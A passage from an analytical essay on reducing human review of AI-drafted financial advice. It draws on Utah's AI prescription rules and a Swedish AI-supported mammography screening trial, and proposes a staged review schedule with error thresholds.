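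Advice firms could borrow several of Utah's rules. The state requires a company to have insurance that covers the AI, or to self-insure, before it enrols a patient. It also writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases to a human. An advice firm would go against that second rule if it paid a manager's bonus out of the savings from fewer reviewing hours.

The medical evidence applies less well to financial advice. Renewing a prescription continues a decision that a clinician has already made, so the closest task in finance is rebalancing a portfolio to an agreed mix, which software has done for years. Writing the technician's first plan is more like making the original diagnosis. Mistakes can also take longer to notice in finance. A patient whose skin peels will notice within days and can stop using the cream, whereas the technician may not learn about a mistake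 for six years.

### A Swedish trial with fewer readings

Breast screening offers stronger evidence, because researchers compared full review with reduced review and waited to see what each had missed. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that system or to one supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

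In January 2026, ecancer reported that interim results showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) gave the full results in The Lancet that month. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and did not produce more false alarms.

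The trial's main measure was interval cancer, meaning cancer that doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. Some interval cancers are tumours the screening missed. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the lighter system was no worse, but weaker evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

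The trial supports going from two readers to one for mammograms that an AI rates as lower risk. It can't show what would happen with no reader, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. Many advice firms already have only one person checking a draft. The result is more relevant to firms where a second person checks the adviser's work, since they could try keeping the second check only for riskier cases.

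A firm could test reduced review by randomly assigning drafts to two groups, one in which every draft is reviewed and one in which only a sample is. Experts who don't know which group a draft came from would then look for errors in both. If full review leaves 0.5% of plans wrong, the firm would need about 4,700 plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1%. A large firm or a supplier could manage that, but a small firm could not.

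### What financial firms have published

No advice firm or financial regulator appears to have published a schedule like Utah's. The closest thing to a setting where one might emerge is the FCA's AI Live Testing, in which the regulator works with firms that are trying out AI systems in real use. The FCA's October 2026 paper on good practice draws on what it learned there, but it does not specify a single model for firms to follow, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Firms therefore have to choose the number of cases and the acceptable error rate themselves. The FCA found that some firms did not even have a formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, National Law Review reports.

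Suppliers tend to describe the stages without giving numbers. In Connect Money's *Earned Autonomy, Not Auto-Pilot*, Brooke Juniper, chief executive of TIFIN Sage, which makes AI for advisers, says that an AI should first assist, then recommend, then act with approval. A firm would allow limited actions without approval only after "sustained trust". The order is sensible, but an adviser's trust can also grow because she has stopped looking for errors, and a firm needs numbers to tell this from trust that has grown because she no longer finds any.

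For a firm that produces 3,000 tax calculations a year, a schedule could look like this, using the costs assumed earlier:

| Stage | What advisers check | When the firm moves on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every calculation, before use | After 600 in a row without a material error, with reviewers catching at least 60% of planted errors |
| 2 | Every calculation, within a week after use | After another 600 on the same terms |
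| 3 | A random 10%, plus every case with a large or irreversible consequence | It stays here and returns to stage 1 after any of the events listed above |

The second stage saves no work, but clients get their answers sooner, and the firm learns how the AI performs when nobody corrects it first. An AI with no errors would reach the third stage in about five months. If the AI's true error rate were 0.1% and few cases had large consequences, the firm would at that stage save nearly $27,000 a year in reviewing time and let through one or two more errors, which would cost clients about $3,200. The firm should set aside some of the savings to compensate them.

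For retirement plans, the firm would also need a way to count what the first check missed without waiting until the client retires, similar to the count of interval cancers in the Swedish trial. The yearly review could provide this if an adviser asked the technician about her plans before opening the old file, then recorded whether last year's plan had left out anything she already knew at the time. If she mentioned her daughter's house again, the firm would learn of its mistake a year before the money was due.
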